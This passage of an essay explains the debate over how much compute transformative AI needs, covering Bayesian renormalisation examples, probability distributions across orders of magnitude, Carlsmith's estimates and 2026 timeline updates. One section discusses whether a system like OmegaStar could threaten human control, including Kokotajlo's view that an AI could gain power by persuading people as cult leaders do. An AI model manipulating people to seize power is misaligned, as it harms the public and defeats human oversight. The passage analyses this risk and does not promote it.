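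Kokotajlo answered with an analogy. Suppose you hear that a town is going to build a bridge, and you have no idea whether it will take 10^2 tons of steel or 10^9. Then you learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons, so you can rule out the highest figures. You would then renormalise, which means spreading their probability over all the remaining amounts instead of piling it onto the largest of them, so very small amounts become more likely too. If you started with equal probability on each of the seven factors of ten, ruling out the top three would raise each of the others from 14% to 25%.

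Joe Collman, one of Shimi's co-reviewers, used two coins to show that renormalising can give the wrong answer. You toss coins x and y. If x is heads, you score 1. If x is tails, you score 2 when y is heads and 3 when y is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. Now you see that y is heads, which rules out a score of 3. Renormalising gives 67% for 1 and 33% for 2. But the tosses are independent, so x is still equally likely to be heads or tails. The right answer is therefore 50% each, with all the probability from 3 going to 2.

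Kokotajlo pointed out that this is still a case of ruling things out and renormalising, if done in enough detail. Seeing that y is heads also rules out half of the ways to score 1, those in which y is tails. He was right, and Collman agreed, but they disagreed about whether requirements for AI behave like the bridge or like the coins.

Bayes' rule shows what the disagreement depends on. If e is the evidence from the essay and k is the number of orders of magnitude required, then

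P(k | e) = P(k) · P(e | k) / Σ P(j) · P(e | j)

where the sum runs over every possible requirement j. Plain renormalising is correct only if the evidence is equally likely for every requirement that remains possible. Take an invented starting point that agrees with Cotra at +12: 5% by +3, 20% by +6 and 50% by +12. In each of the other rows, the evidence raises the probability at +12 to 80%.

| View of the evidence | How likely the evidence is if the requirement is +1 to +6, +7 to +12, or more | By +3 | By +6 | By +12 |
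|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| No bearing on low requirements, like the coins | 1 : 2 : 0.4 | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Renormalising, like the bridge | 1 : 1 : 0.25 | 8% | 32% | 80% |
| Favours low requirements | 1 : 0.7 : 0.2 | 10% | 39% | 80% |

So two people can agree completely about +12 and still differ by a factor of two about +6. On any of these views, the evidence adds little to the absolute probability for +3.

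Collman leaned towards the coins because most of his probability for very low requirements came from surprises, such as several techniques reinforcing each other in ways nobody expected. He guessed off the top of his head that surprises accounted for 80% of his probability below +4, and straightforward scaling for the other 20%. The essay is about straightforward scaling, so it raises only that part. If someone starts with 10% below +4, eight percentage points stay the same and two become 3.2, for a total of about 11% instead of the 16% that renormalising would give.

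Kokotajlo leaned the other way because he thought the arguments that +12 is enough were nearly as strong for +11, and nearly as strong again for +10. If so, they also make requirements of +11 or +12 less likely, and low requirements should gain more than a proportional share of the probability. He thought the range up to +6 should have about as much probability as the range from +7 to +12, as in the last row of the table.

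He also admitted that his choice of +12 was a little suspicious, since a person who could make the case with +6 would normally have done so. He had other reasons for the choice, including not wanting to publish a recipe. He accepted that his calculations for Crystal Nights are evidence that a version with +6 wouldn't work.

Taken further than he took it, that concession means that how well the argument holds at +6 depends on which designs made it convincing at +12. With 10^29 FLOP, Crystal Nights would have to be a trillion times more efficient than evolution, and Neuromorph could run 10,000 simulated brain-years instead of ten billion, so someone convinced mainly by these two designs has no reason to raise their probability at +6. OmegaStar and Amp get gradually worse as the budget shrinks, so someone convinced by them has a good reason to raise it.

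### The case against a spike

Kokotajlo had another argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone updates. If you give 80% by +12 but only 20% by +6, then 60% of your probability lies between +7 and +12. The smoothest curve he could draw under those conditions still rose steeply towards +12 and then dropped sharply. With such a curve, you think a requirement of +11 is far more likely than one of +13, and he saw no way anyone could know enough to tell such outlandish amounts apart. He proposed that anyone with 80% by +12 should have at least 50% by +9 and around 25% by +6.

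Shimi defended the drop by arguing that if all those designs failed with a trillion times more compute, something fundamental would have to be missing, and another factor of ten would hardly help. He called his reasoning a bit weird, but it is a sensible reason to put little probability just above +12 orders of magnitude. It doesn't explain why so much probability should lie just below that point.

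Kokotajlo's own minimum isn't very smooth either. It puts about 4% on each order of magnitude up to +6, about 8% on each from +7 to +9, and 10% on each from +10 to +12. Only 20% remains for everything beyond, so the curve has to fall soon after +12. The minimum puts 55% between +7 and +12, close to the 60% he called overconfident. The argument works against giving +6 almost no chance, but it isn't precise enough to choose between 20% and 25%.

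Shimi also suggested keeping separate distributions for separate routes to transformative AI. The essay might convince a reader that scaled-up versions of current methods would need less compute than they had thought, but not that those methods will get there before another approach does, and a single distribution would hide that difference.

The discussion ended without agreement. Collman was confident that the right probability for low requirements lies between full renormalising and no change, but he didn't know where. Kokotajlo conceded that readers aren't completely ignorant of how the evidence bears on different requirements, but he still thought that for most readers the low requirements should gain the most probability.

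### Carlsmith's numbers and a test from the past

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written a report on the risks of power-seeking AI, used a similar method and reached lower figures. His target was slightly different from transformative AI: he was forecasting AI with advanced abilities that can make plans and understand its strategic situation. He put the chance of such a system at 25% by +6 and 65% by +12. He also gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, compared with Kokotajlo's 50% for that year.

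Carlsmith at first thought Kokotajlo was claiming that the probability at +6 must be at least half the probability at +12, which would require a nearly flat distribution. After they cleared that up, he accepted something close to the argument against spikes for anyone who starts from 80%. His own 65% leaves more probability above +12, so his curve can be fairly flat and still have most of its probability above +6. Kokotajlo agreed, and thought 20% and 50% should lead to much the same decisions. Carlsmith was less sure, particularly for someone who thinks early arrival would be much more dangerous.

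They also disagreed about what better scores would mean, though both expected the trends for language models to continue for a few more orders of magnitude. Carlsmith pointed to DeepMind's language model Gopher, which had gained much less from its larger size in mathematics, logic and common sense than in other subjects. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but their developers also changed the training, for example by rewarding correct solutions, so the improvement doesn't show what size alone would have achieved.

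Another challenge was whether the same reasoning would have produced false alarms in earlier decades, since people could always have imagined that a trillion times more compute would lead to something amazing. Kokotajlo replied that in 2010 nobody had scaling trends to extrapolate, and that experts shown a description of Amp would have doubted that it could write grammatical English. Compute for AI was also growing more slowly, by one or two orders of magnitude a decade instead of five or six. If someone in 2010 had spread an 80% probability of such an outcome evenly over the next twelve orders of magnitude, they would have given it a 7% to 13% chance of happening in the following decade, compared with 33% to 40% at the later growth rate.

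The reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend less on the sketches and more on the trends. He conceded that Neuromorph and Skunkworks do poorly on this test, because people could have described both long ago with about as much confidence. He thought the two added only a little probability.

### From a working system to a transformed world

Even a design that works as described might not be transformative. A commenter on the reviewers' post argued that OmegaStar would need several more orders of magnitude of compute to seriously threaten human control. Winning StarCraft takes thousands of actions, while taking power in the real world might take billions, with far more to see and interpret at each step. The commenter still expected something crazy to happen by 2030 if the scaling laws held, but thought the case for an AI takeover by then was weaker.

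Kokotajlo expected a system trained on thousands of games to learn much of what it needs for longer plans. He also thought it could do without robots or a detailed model of the physical world, because it could gain power by persuading people, as politicians and cult leaders do. So the two disagree about both what the system can do and how much it would have to do. Extra compute affects what it can do, but how much it would have to do depends on politics and human psychology.

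Transformative AI is also a broader category than AI that could take over. A system could qualify by doing ordinary work very cheaply, but that would require companies to adopt it, regulators to permit it, and factories and laboratories to keep up. In Kokotajlo's story, computers become a trillion times faster but these institutions do not, and he allows only five years.

### What Cotra and Kokotajlo expect now

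Both have moved to much earlier dates. By 2022, Cotra had brought her median forward to 2040. In January 2026, she published forecasts for the end of that year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. According to a summary of that post, the January forecasts included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts.

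Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One milestone it forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median forecast for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its dates slightly earlier again.

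Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own improvement, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". It also quoted Cotra as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, which was her description of an extrapolation and not her median estimate.

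Much of the alarm followed a report by METR, the research organisation where Cotra works. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the most important evidence removed from the published version, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones reports that Cotra herself called for far more and better evidence.

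Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considers fully automated AI research a realistic possibility for 2027, but puts the chance below 50% and worries that some people treat it as the expected outcome. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work, in which the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

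Like Cotra, the AI Futures Project estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, but its newer forecasts base the estimate on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, rather than on brains or evolution. They also no longer hold ideas fixed at those of 2020. Algorithms improve throughout the forecast, and AI does more and more of the work of improving them. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, that will support Kokotajlo's dates, but it won't show that the ideas of 2020 would have been enough with 10^35 FLOP.

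A rough calculation shows that his current view depends little on the old argument. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute has grown by about six orders of magnitude since 2020, and AI has not yet changed the world as the industrial revolution did. The distribution he considered a reasonable minimum put 25% of the probability by +6 orders of magnitude, 50% by +9 and 80% by +12. Removing the first 25% and renormalising leaves a 33% chance by +9 and 73% by +12. At about one order of magnitude a year, +9 comes around 2029. The calculation ignores any delay between building a system and seeing its effects, and it treats better algorithms as interchangeable with compute. But it gives only about a one in three chance by the end of the decade, so his expectation of 2027 must come mainly from newer evidence about how quickly AI is speeding up its own development.
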